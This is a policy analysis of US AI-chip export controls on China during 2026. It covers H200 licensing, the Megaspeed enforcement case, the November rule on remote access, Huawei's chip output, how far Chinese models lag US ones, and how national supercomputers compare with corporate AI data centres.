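In late 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The rule followed in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X narrowly qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900. Nvidia's B200 is well over both limits.

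The exporter has to meet several conditions:

- Total shipments of the chip to China and Macau can't exceed 50% of the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- The sale must not delay any order from an American customer or divert foundry capacity from chips for American users.
- The buyer has to screen its own users and list any remote users from embargoed countries.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment in the United States.

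The condition on delays is hard to meet while memory is sold out. Each H200 carries six stacks of high-bandwidth memory that could go into a newer chip, so an exporter has to show that no American customer is waiting for that memory.

Testing the chips in the United States also let the government collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but chips that come from Taiwan for testing are imports.

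For months, hardly any chips were shipped. In July, Levi Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, described a growing group of licensed buyers but negligible deliveries. China had its own approval process, and the first H200s for ByteDance and Tencent arrived only in August, as James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Each company's American licences reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but most of those had to stay outside mainland China. This requirement fits awkwardly with the January rule, which keeps the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites in other countries.

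Sales then picked up briefly. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products (the generation that includes the H200) to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to a Reuters report that Ya Libnan published as *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

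At an assumed price of $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 H200s. That many chips would be enough for a large training run but would have only about 5% of Colossus 2's computing power.

### Megaspeed and rented chips

Throughout these changes, a Chinese company could legally rent chips that it could not import. BIS had concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, and repeated that position in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

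Chinese companies made use of this. Morales (2026) reports in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* that a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore gained access to more than 2,000 B200s in a Norwegian data centre run by the British company Nscale. The subsidiary supplied 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025.

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that sold Chinese customers computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, made the issue urgent. Investigators also suspected that some of the chips themselves had gone to China, which would have broken the existing rules.

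A joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gives the official timeline. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents inspected the company with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) reports that Singapore had begun its own inquiry in February 2025 into possible false declarations about servers.

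The New York Times reported that the American investigation into Megaspeed stalled after Nvidia's lawyer intervened, according to Stanciuc's *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (2026). Much of the account comes from unnamed officials, and the Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book". There were no public charges or court filings by 1 December 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

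The affair became a political crisis in November 2026, when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid upsetting relations with China, according to the Associated Press article *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Newsday, 2026).

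The Megaspeed case exposes a weakness in enforcement, whatever the courts decide. BIS can set a precise threshold for a chip, but it depends on sellers and foreign authorities to find out where the chip goes. The investigation had been open for at least five months before Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. Reports put the total value of the two companies' deals at $12 billion. The government does prosecute smugglers. The two departments count 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, involving billions of dollars' worth of chips.

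### The November 2026 rule

On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed most of the rental route with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, which took effect before the public had commented on it. The rule refers to AI as "super intelligence", following an executive order. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). This is unusual for a Commerce rule and probably reflects the dispute between Bessent and Lutnick.

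The rule's main provision requires anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips for use in data centres to get a licence if they know that the chips will give a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. In American export law, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability, so a seller can't escape the requirement by not asking. The requirement also applies when a data centre takes on such a customer after receiving its chips. BIS reviews these applications case by case.

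"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, at one site or across sites that share work as a single system. In familiar chips, that is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 760 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 330 B200s

ByteDance's 2,000 B200s in Norway total 72 million TPP, six times the limit. A company that rented 760 H100s for nine months and used them at 40% of their rated speed could complete a training run of about 7×10^24 FLOP. That is below the EU's threshold for stricter rules and about a seventieth of Grok 4's training compute. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough chips for research and for serving modest numbers of users, but a frontier training run would need a licence.

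The requirement has one large exception, for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in online shops or videos on social media. ByteDance runs some of the largest in the world. The same chips can rank videos and train a language model on the same day, so enforcement will depend on what customers and data centres report about how they use the chips.

The rule's second provision requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the required reports are filed. An American cloud company can still equip its own data centre in Malaysia, while a local competitor has to apply for a licence. The exemption makes sense for enforcement, since American companies are easier to investigate, but it also gives them a commercial advantage.

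BIS also tightened a January 2025 rule that makes foundries check their customers. A foundry must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless the designer has approval or the chip meets certain tests. The change gives designers from countries that need licences fewer ways to overcome that presumption. Without such checks, a Chinese company could order chips of its own design from TSMC instead of buying Nvidia's.

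News reports got some of this wrong. BIS made the rule effective on publication in the Federal Register, on 19 November, but the Associated Press wrote on 16 November that it had taken effect immediately. The official text covers data centres "wherever located", based on who their customers are, so it applies in Norway too. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) described limits on data centres *in* embargoed countries. The 90-day period to get licences, which ends in mid-February 2027, is for data centres already serving the restricted customers, but Johnson wrote that it was for companies with pending or ongoing chip sales.

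The rule may still change, since comments are open until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the treatment of linked sites to be among the main points of dispute. The firm also thinks some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rental arrangements could be challenged.

### The bills in Congress

BIS can reverse its own rules quickly, as it did with the H20, and members of Congress from both parties want to make such reversals harder. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three chip bills to the defence bill that Congress passes every year, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

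The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, as Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. BIS already refuses such sales by default, so the main effect would be to stop a president from approving them as part of a trade deal. The Chip Security Act aims to help the Commerce Department track chips after export. The Match Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match US limits on chipmaking equipment. The proposal has caused friction with the Dutch government, even though the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led chip alliance, in June, according to Martindale (2026) in *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win*.

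Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the bills needed on 3 December, the day Huang testified before his committee. By 8 December the House text of the defence bill included all three, and Bloomberg expected Congress to pass it within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

### Deny or sell?

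People who favour denying China AI chips argue that computing power limits what Chinese developers can build, and that the most capable models will have military uses. BIS's November rule lists uses including weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. They also argue that every chip sold to China narrows the American lead. Senator Jim Banks, who sponsors the AI Overwatch Act, describes chip sales as helping an enemy. In a survey for the Ronald Reagan Institute, 57% of Americans supported strict limits on sales of the most advanced chips to China and 36% opposed them, according to Prokerala's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026).

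Huang has been the best-known advocate of selling AI chips to China. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be a disservice to the United States. His main argument is that developers who write programs for Nvidia's chips find it hard to switch, so as long as Chinese companies buy from Nvidia, they have less reason to improve the software for Huawei's chips. Sales also fund Nvidia's research and keep that money from Huawei. If the US government blocks sales, Huawei gets a captive market in the world's second-largest economy and may later compete with Nvidia elsewhere.

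Much depends on whether an imported chip adds to China's supply or replaces a Chinese one:

net gain in computing power = imported chips × (1 − share replaced)

If Nvidia sold China 500,000 H200s and Chinese manufacturers still sold everything they could make, China would gain the full 500,000 H100-equivalents. If the imports cut domestic output by 300,000 H100-equivalents, China would gain only 200,000. The first case is closer to reality in 2026, because Huawei's output is limited by shortages of good logic dies and memory rather than by a lack of customers. In the short run, sales therefore add to China's computing power almost one for one.

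Over a longer period, imports could replace more domestic chips, since manufacturers that expect fewer orders invest less. But this depends on the Chinese government letting companies choose which chips to buy, and it hasn't. It discouraged purchases of the H20 and rationed the H200 with import licences of its own. It evidently sees the dependence that Huang wants to preserve as a risk, and it will go on subsidising domestic chips whether Nvidia sells there or not. Dependence is also useful to the United States only if it is prepared to cut off supplies at some point, and each cutoff or threat of one gives Chinese buyers another reason to switch.

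The January 2026 rule was a compromise between the two, allowing limited sales of chips that were a generation old. It takes about 2.3 H200s to match the arithmetic performance of one B200, so Chinese developers would have had to pay for more chips and more electricity to do the same work. But the cap was generous, at 50% of shipments to American customers. If American customers had bought a million H200s, China could have bought 500,000, which together would have had a third of the computing power of Colossus 2.

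Neither theory fully explains what the Trump administration did. It also used chips as a bargaining tool in trade talks and as a source of revenue, and it changed the rules during those talks. Restrictions on Chinese companies were looser by January 2026 than in early 2025, then tighter again by November, which makes it harder to judge the controls by their results.

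## Have export controls slowed Chinese AI?

Export controls have held back Chinese chipmaking much more clearly than Chinese models. In 2026 Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. But the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only about three to ten months, depending on the measure. Chinese developers have made up for some of the missing hardware by importing and renting chips, by designing models that need less computation, and probably by training on the outputs of American models.

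### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates in its 2026 study of Huawei that the company will make 1.5 million Ascend chips that year, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Together they equal 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips equal 23 million H100s, so the average chips compare like this:

Huawei: 880,000 ÷ 1,500,000 = 0.59 H100-equivalents per chip

Nvidia: 23,000,000 ÷ 5,900,000 = 3.9 H100-equivalents per chip

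Huawei makes about 25% as many chips as Nvidia, and its average chip has about 15% of the computing power of Nvidia's, so its total output of computing power is about 3.8% of Nvidia's. Even at the upper ends of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, the figure is only 6%.

Epoch AI thinks memory limits Huawei's chip production, so it worked out how many chips Huawei could make with the memory from each source. The last column of the table below is calculated from the chips' rated speeds.

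| Chip | Number in 2026 | Source of memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

The smuggling figures are the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch AI inferred them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two distributors of Samsung products, assumed a price of $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative. But the smuggling figures don't affect the conclusion much. Without smuggled memory, Huawei would make about 230,000 fewer chips and its share would fall to about 3%.

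Other estimates differ more. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei was planning for up to 1.6 million dies, enough for only about 800,000 chips with two logic dies each. For 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips, a quarter of Epoch AI's later figure. Stockpiles of foreign parts probably explain much of that difference, since they let Huawei make more chips than Chinese factories alone could support.

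Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for 80% of China's domestic AI computing power. On that assumption, all Chinese designers together would produce about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, just under 5% of Nvidia's output. The percentage would be even smaller if the American total also included chips designed by Google, Amazon and AMD.

### The memory shortage

Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the last months of 2024, before the American controls on it took effect. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share of that stockpile in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on smuggling and two Chinese manufacturers, CXMT and the much smaller XMC.

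To see what China could sustain without foreign memory, Epoch AI also estimated how many chips Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. It split the gap with Nvidia into the amount of usable memory each company gets and the computing power it builds around each gigabyte:

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9.1 ≈ 100

In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so it produces about 200 times as much computing power in total. The memory gap should shrink to 11-fold by 2028 as the Chinese memory maker CXMT expands. CXMT was starting 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and the research firm SemiAnalysis expects 100,000 a month in 2028. But Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's, which offsets much of the gain. Huawei would make about a million H100-equivalents from Chinese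 HBM in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output.

The gap is smaller in memory bandwidth, which matters most when a model is writing long answers. By that measure, Huawei's output from Chinese HBM would be 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028.

Smuggling more HBM would help Huawei, but only on an implausible scale. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it could get from Chinese suppliers, it would have to spend more than $40 billion and would still produce only 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, China starts 2 million memory wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, at most 18% of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028.

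### Weaker chips, larger systems

As memory becomes easier to get, Huawei's logic dies will hold it back more. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits 224 million. SMIC's next process should be only about 20% denser. TSMC is also moving to denser processes, so Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep its twofold lead until 2030.

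SMIC can't buy EUV lithography machines, and Chinese engineers are trying to build their own. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic. Epoch AI doesn't expect advanced Chinese machines until after 2030.

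Huawei nevertheless plans to quadruple the performance of its chips between the 950 and the 970, due in late 2028. Because SMIC's process will contribute so little to that gain, Huawei will have to use larger dies or put more of them in each package, which makes defects more costly. Even if the plan works, the 970 will roughly match Nvidia's B200, which came out in late 2024.

Huawei's chips compare better with Nvidia's when price is taken into account. Epoch AI assumes that a Huawei Ascend 950DT costs $20,000 and an Nvidia B300 costs $40,000. At those prices, a dollar buys the same memory bandwidth from either company, but about 3.4 times as much arithmetic performance from Nvidia.

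Huawei also compensates by linking more chips together. Nvidia's standard rack connects 72 chips, and each can exchange data with any of the others at full speed. Huawei's new SuperPoD, due in late 2026, connects 8,192 chips. At 4-bit precision, its rated speed roughly equals that of 17 Nvidia racks, which hold 1,224 chips in total.

Data travels quickly between neighbouring chips in the SuperPoD but has to share crowded links to reach distant ones, so the system's performance depends on whether software can keep most of the traffic local. Huawei hasn't published measurements that would show whether it can.

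For the longer term, Huawei is working on *LogicFolding*, a method of stacking two layers of logic on top of each other. It is trying the method on phone chips first, and reports that the 2026 version has 54% more transistors per square millimetre and uses 41% less power. AI chips are harder because they run much hotter and have larger dies. At the defect density that gives a 137 mm² phone chip a yield of 70%, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work. If a factory bonds whole wafers together, it can't remove the bad dies first, so both layers have to be good:

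phone chip: 0.70 × 0.70 = 49%

AI chip: 0.12 × 0.12 ≈ 1.4%

Huawei doesn't plan to use LogicFolding in an Ascend chip until 2030. Nvidia should have stacked logic on a denser process in 2028.

The controls are probably the main reason for the gap in chips, since without them Huawei could have ordered from the same factories as Nvidia. In 2024 Huawei got around them by buying about $500 million of wafers from TSMC through another company. Its best chip of 2025, the 910C, combined TSMC logic with South Korean memory. The 950 relies more on Chinese suppliers, so Huawei had to use smaller dies and, in half of its planned 2026 production, slower memory.

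### The gap between models

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the most recent comparison, measures each leading open-weight model's lag from the date a closed model first reached the same score on an index that covers several years. Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Beijing company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December, with no better open-weight model released, the lag had grown to 93 days. Lags measured at release are therefore shorter than the average lag over time.

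Epoch AI made a similar comparison with its capability index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared models by the length of the tasks they can complete. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, ran its own tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Source | Date | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Average since January 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models | 4 months |
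| Mozilla | September 2026 | Open and closed models, by task length | 4.4 months |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | 8 months |

Most of these figures compare open-weight with closed models rather than Chinese with American ones. The two comparisons are similar because the leading open-weight models are Chinese and the leading closed models are American. But such figures leave out Chinese models with private weights and models that American companies have built but not released.

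The measured gap between Chinese models and the leading model depends heavily on the choice of tests. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of its main index, with 60% of the weight on tests whose questions or answers are private. Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the leading model by 3 points on the old version and by 12 on the new one (46 against 58). By November the top score had risen to 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* page.

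Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, which may explain part of the change. The new index also has harder tests, so some of the extra gap may come from their difficulty rather than from the questions being private. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score on one coding test but scored 34% on scientific research tasks, where the leading model scored 63%. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, also found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. The longer estimates are probably more accurate for difficult new work.

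The difference is especially clear in hacking. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot chose to publish, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

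*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found a much wider gap. Kimi K3 was asked to exploit 41 known flaws in the engine that runs programs in the Chrome browser. It never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results compare the models' abilities rather than what the public can do with them.

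The gap may be shrinking. The Decoder reports that an earlier analysis by the British institute put open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025.

A lag in months can be converted into a rough shortfall in computing power. Suppose frontier training compute grows fivefold a year and better algorithms triple what each operation achieves. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year, and

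shortfall = 15^(lag in years)

A three-month lag corresponds to 50% of the leader's training compute, a four-month lag to about 40%, and a ten-month lag to about 10%. These gaps are much smaller than the 25-fold gap between Huawei's output and Nvidia's.

One reason is that a single training run needs only a small part of a country's chips. A run of Grok 4's size takes at least 53,000 H100s for nine months. On paper, Huawei's 2026 output would be enough for 16 such runs at once. The shortage is more likely to limit how many companies can attempt a run that large, how many experiments they can do beforehand and how many users they can serve afterwards.

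Huawei's chips are also harder to use than their rated speeds suggest. Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek, a laboratory in Hangzhou, train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips. Chinese developers still prefer them when they can get them, according to Epoch AI.

### How Chinese developers have coped

Chinese developers say that a lack of computing power holds them back. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that OpenAI could devote huge amounts of compute to research while his team needed most of its compute to serve customers. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at no more than 20%.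 In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed gaps in the model's general knowledge to a smaller training run.

Lin's description fits what Chinese companies released in 2026, though developers may find it convenient to blame chips for other shortcomings. 佘 (2026) points out in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that these companies released small, fast models but no flagships from late July until Kimi K3.1 Pro arrived in October. A chip shortage could explain the pause, but so could the ordinary timing of releases.

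DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, is the best-known example of designing around the shortage. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, because it sends the token to a few of its many specialised parts, called *experts*. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives:

6 × 37×10^9 × 14.8×10^12 = 3.3×10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek's final training run used 2,048 Nvidia H800s for about two months. The model used only some of its parameters for each token, and using all of them would have taken 18 times as much computation. DeepSeek estimated the rental cost of the chips at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments.

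DeepSeek adopted some of its methods in direct response to the export rules. To make up for the H800's slow links, it set aside 20 of the 132 processing blocks on each chip to manage communication, and arranged the work so that data moved while other blocks were calculating. It also did much of the arithmetic at 8 bits and compressed the stored results that a model rereads for each new token.

Moonshot has also focused on reducing memory use. In an ordinary language model, the stored results grow with the length of the text. In a 2025 test model, Moonshot replaced three of every four layers with *linear attention*, a design that keeps a fixed-size summary instead. This cut the stored data by up to 75%. Kimi K3 also mixes the two kinds of layer. Such methods are especially useful on chips with slow memory, like most of Huawei's.

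Chinese researchers have also written more about saving compute. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) counted papers on topics such as compressing models and making inference more efficient, and found that the Chinese total rose relative to the American one after the October 2022 controls. But they compared the number of these papers rather than their share of each country's AI papers, so overall growth in Chinese AI research could explain some of the rise.

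None of this gives Chinese companies a lasting advantage in efficiency, because DeepSeek published its methods and American developers with many more chips can use them too. Chinese developers have also needed other ways to get computing power.

One of these is renting chips abroad. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in data centres in Southeast Asia. Comparisons based on Chinese chip production understate what Chinese developers can use because they leave out this rented capacity, and nobody has published a reliable total for it. The models compared above don't reflect November's American rule on large rentals, because Moonshot had already finished Kimi K3.1 Pro by then.

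Developers can also save compute by distilling American models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2% of the text DeepSeek used to train V3. That is far too little to replace pre-training, but it could be very useful in later training, when a developer teaches a model to reason, write code and use tools.

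The Decoder reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, later made a similar accusation against Moonshot. Moonshot replied that Kimi K3's gains came from its own changes to the model's design. 佘 adds that K3.1 Pro was better still, even though American companies had by then strengthened their defences against distillation. This is weak evidence against the accusation, since Moonshot could have collected outputs earlier and outsiders don't know how well the defences work.

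If distillation did help Chinese companies, the small gap between American and Chinese models makes chips look less important than they are, because American companies used the compute needed to train the models that were distilled. Distillation can also help a company catch up without helping it move ahead.

### Have the controls made China more self-reliant?

Jensen Huang's warning about a captive market for Huawei is part of a wider objection that the controls have strengthened the industry they were meant to hold back. Chinese engineers who have to use Huawei's chips also find faults in its software and help fix them. Epoch AI thinks this could eventually make Huawei's software competitive, though it is still years behind Nvidia's.

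China appears to be investing rapidly in machines for bonding chips together. Besi, a Dutch company that makes them, got 27% of its sales from China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the last quarter. Export controls don't cover most of the machines needed to stack two layers of chips, which helps explain why Huawei has chosen to stack them. CXMT plans to expand even faster in HBM.

However, China was trying to replace foreign chips long before 2022. It set up a national semiconductor fund in 2014, and its five-year plan for 2016 to 2020 made technological self-reliance a priority. The controls gave Chinese companies a stronger commercial reason to take part in this existing programme. They probably helped SMIC and CXMT, which gained customers that would otherwise have bought from TSMC and the South Korean memory makers. Huawei also gained customers, but it lost access to the factories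 that could have made its best designs.

So far the extra effort hasn't made up for the lost access. Even in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei's output in 2030 would be well below Nvidia's expected output in 2028. The objection is stronger for the 2030s, when China might have its own EUV machines and experience with stacked chips. How much this matters depends on whether a lead of a few years now is worth facing a stronger competitor later.

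A related argument is that the controls have pushed China towards open-weight models. One plausible reason is that a company with too few chips to serve users around the world can publish its model and let others run it on their own hardware. But Chinese policy was encouraging open development by 2015, and Meta published its Llama models though it had no shortage of chips.

Jin and colleagues looked for a link in records from GitHub, a website where programmers share code in projects called repositories. They counted *forks*, the copies developers make of a repository to use or change it, and compared activity before and after four American policy events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022 and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

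For repositories related to language models, weekly forks rose by 0.143 per repository among developers classed as Chinese and by 0.012 among those classed as American. The difference of 0.131 is about one extra fork a week for every eight repositories. Jin and colleagues describe this as an association, and the study's design doesn't support a stronger claim.

The main problem is that the study guessed developers' locations from the time of day. It counted activity from 00:00 to 17:59 as Chinese and everything later as American. GitHub's public records use Coordinated Universal Time. If the study did too, the "Chinese" group covers 18 hours of the day, including working hours in India and Europe and the morning on the American east coast, while the "American" group covers only six. A worldwide rise in interest could then look like a mainly Chinese one.

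Other events around the same dates may also have affected the results. The baseline for the October 2022 controls was the week before them, which was mostly a national holiday in China, so activity would have risen afterwards anyway. DeepSeek released V3 just over three weeks after the December 2024 controls. Jin and colleagues also compared the results with repositories unrelated to language models, which should remove most of the holiday's effect but not the effect of an important new model. With only four policy events, one such coincidence could change the result considerably.

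### What would have happened without the controls?

Measuring the effect on models would require estimating how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls, starting with how many chips Chinese companies would have bought. Nvidia said in 2023 that China and the other restricted markets had been bringing in 20–25% of its data-centre revenue. A fifth of its 2026 output would be 4.6 million H100-equivalents, about five times what Huawei will make. Chinese companies might have bought fewer, since American demand has grown enormously and Beijing might have discouraged imports anyway. Supply is also limited, so their purchases would have left fewer chips for American developers.

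The effect on Chinese models depends on how much of that computing power would have gone into training them. The earlier formula suggests that doubling the training compute behind the best Chinese models would have put them about three months further ahead, and that a fivefold increase would have put them seven months further ahead, enough to close most of the measured gaps. These figures count only the compute used for training, so they leave out the benefit of more experiments. They also leave out the possibility that developers with plenty of chips would have worked less hard on efficiency.

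By this rough estimate, the controls have probably delayed Chinese developers by several months, but the evidence doesn't rule out a much smaller effect. Some of the gap would exist without the controls, because American companies have more money and were already ahead before the first chip controls in 2022.

A better test would compare Chinese developers that lost different amounts of access. For example, the United States put Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, on its Entity List in January 2025 but did not list Moonshot at the same time. If companies like these had been improving at the same rate before the listing, a difference afterwards would be evidence of an effect. Researchers would need to know how much compute each company owned, rented and used for training, which none of them fully discloses. They would also have to account for the US government not choosing its targets at random,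 and for Chinese developers learning from one another's published models.

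## How do national supercomputers compare with companies' AI data centres?

By the usual ranking, the world's fastest supercomputer is Chinese, even though China can't buy the best American chips. LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, leads the November 2026 TOP500 list with 2.198 exaflops (2.198×10^18 operations a second). El Capitan, at the US Energy Department's Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, is second with 1.809 exaflops. But Colossus 2, the largest known company data centre, has more than 30 times El Capitan's AI computing power and at least 75 times LineShine's.

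The list also now changes very little between editions. TOP500 (2026) counted only 27 new systems in November, by far the fewest ever, and the same ten machines led as in June. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) counted 45 a year earlier and already described that list as weak. At 27 new machines every six months, replacing all 500 would take more than nine years. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links the slowdown to AI data centres taking up the new hardware.

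### What the ranking measures

High Performance Linpack, the TOP500 test, solves one enormous set of linear equations with 64-bit numbers. Solving n equations takes about (2/3)n³ operations, and the score is that number divided by the time taken. Dongarra (2026), in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*, gives n as 37,647,359 for LineShine's run:

(2/3) × 37,647,359³ ≈ 3.56×10^22 operations

3.56×10^22 ÷ 2.198×10^18 ≈ 16,200 seconds, or four and a half hours

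At 8 bytes per number, the equations fill 11.3 petabytes, most of the machine's 13 petabytes of memory. The test is a reasonable guide to how a machine will handle simulations that need 64-bit precision. Neural networks don't need it, so a related test called HPL-MxP comes closer to AI work. It solves the same kind of problem mostly in lower precision, then corrects the rough answer until it is as accurate as a 64-bit one. The order changes completely, as the June results in TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) show:

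| Machine | Linpack (exaflops) | Mixed precision (exaflops) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan (US) | 1.809 | 16.7 | 9.2× |
| Aurora (US) | 1.012 | 11.6 | 11.5× |
| Frontier (US) | 1.353 | 11.4 | 8.4× |
| LineShine (China) | 2.198 | 7.92 | 3.6× |

LineShine gains so little from lower precision because its processor, the LX2, is only four times as fast at 16 bits (241.2 trillion operations a second) as at 64 bits (60.3 trillion). An H100 is about 15 times as fast at 16 bits as at 64, because Nvidia devotes most of the chip's arithmetic circuits to low-precision operations.

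Two machines with similar Linpack scores can perform very differently on AI work. Microsoft's Eagle, which uses H100s, scores 0.56 exaflops, and Japan's Fugaku, which has no GPUs, scores 0.44. At 8-bit precision, Eagle is nearly seven times as fast as Fugaku, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025).

Many of the largest AI machines are also missing from the TOP500 list, because taking part is voluntary. To run Linpack, a cloud company would have to take its chips off paying work for several hours and reveal the size of its machine to competitors. Eagle is the only top-ten machine from one of the big cloud companies. Cozma (2026) asks in *TOP500 at ISC’26* why Colossus 2, which has more than 550,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, isn't on the list when the Italian oil company Eni has submitted two machines that made the top ten.

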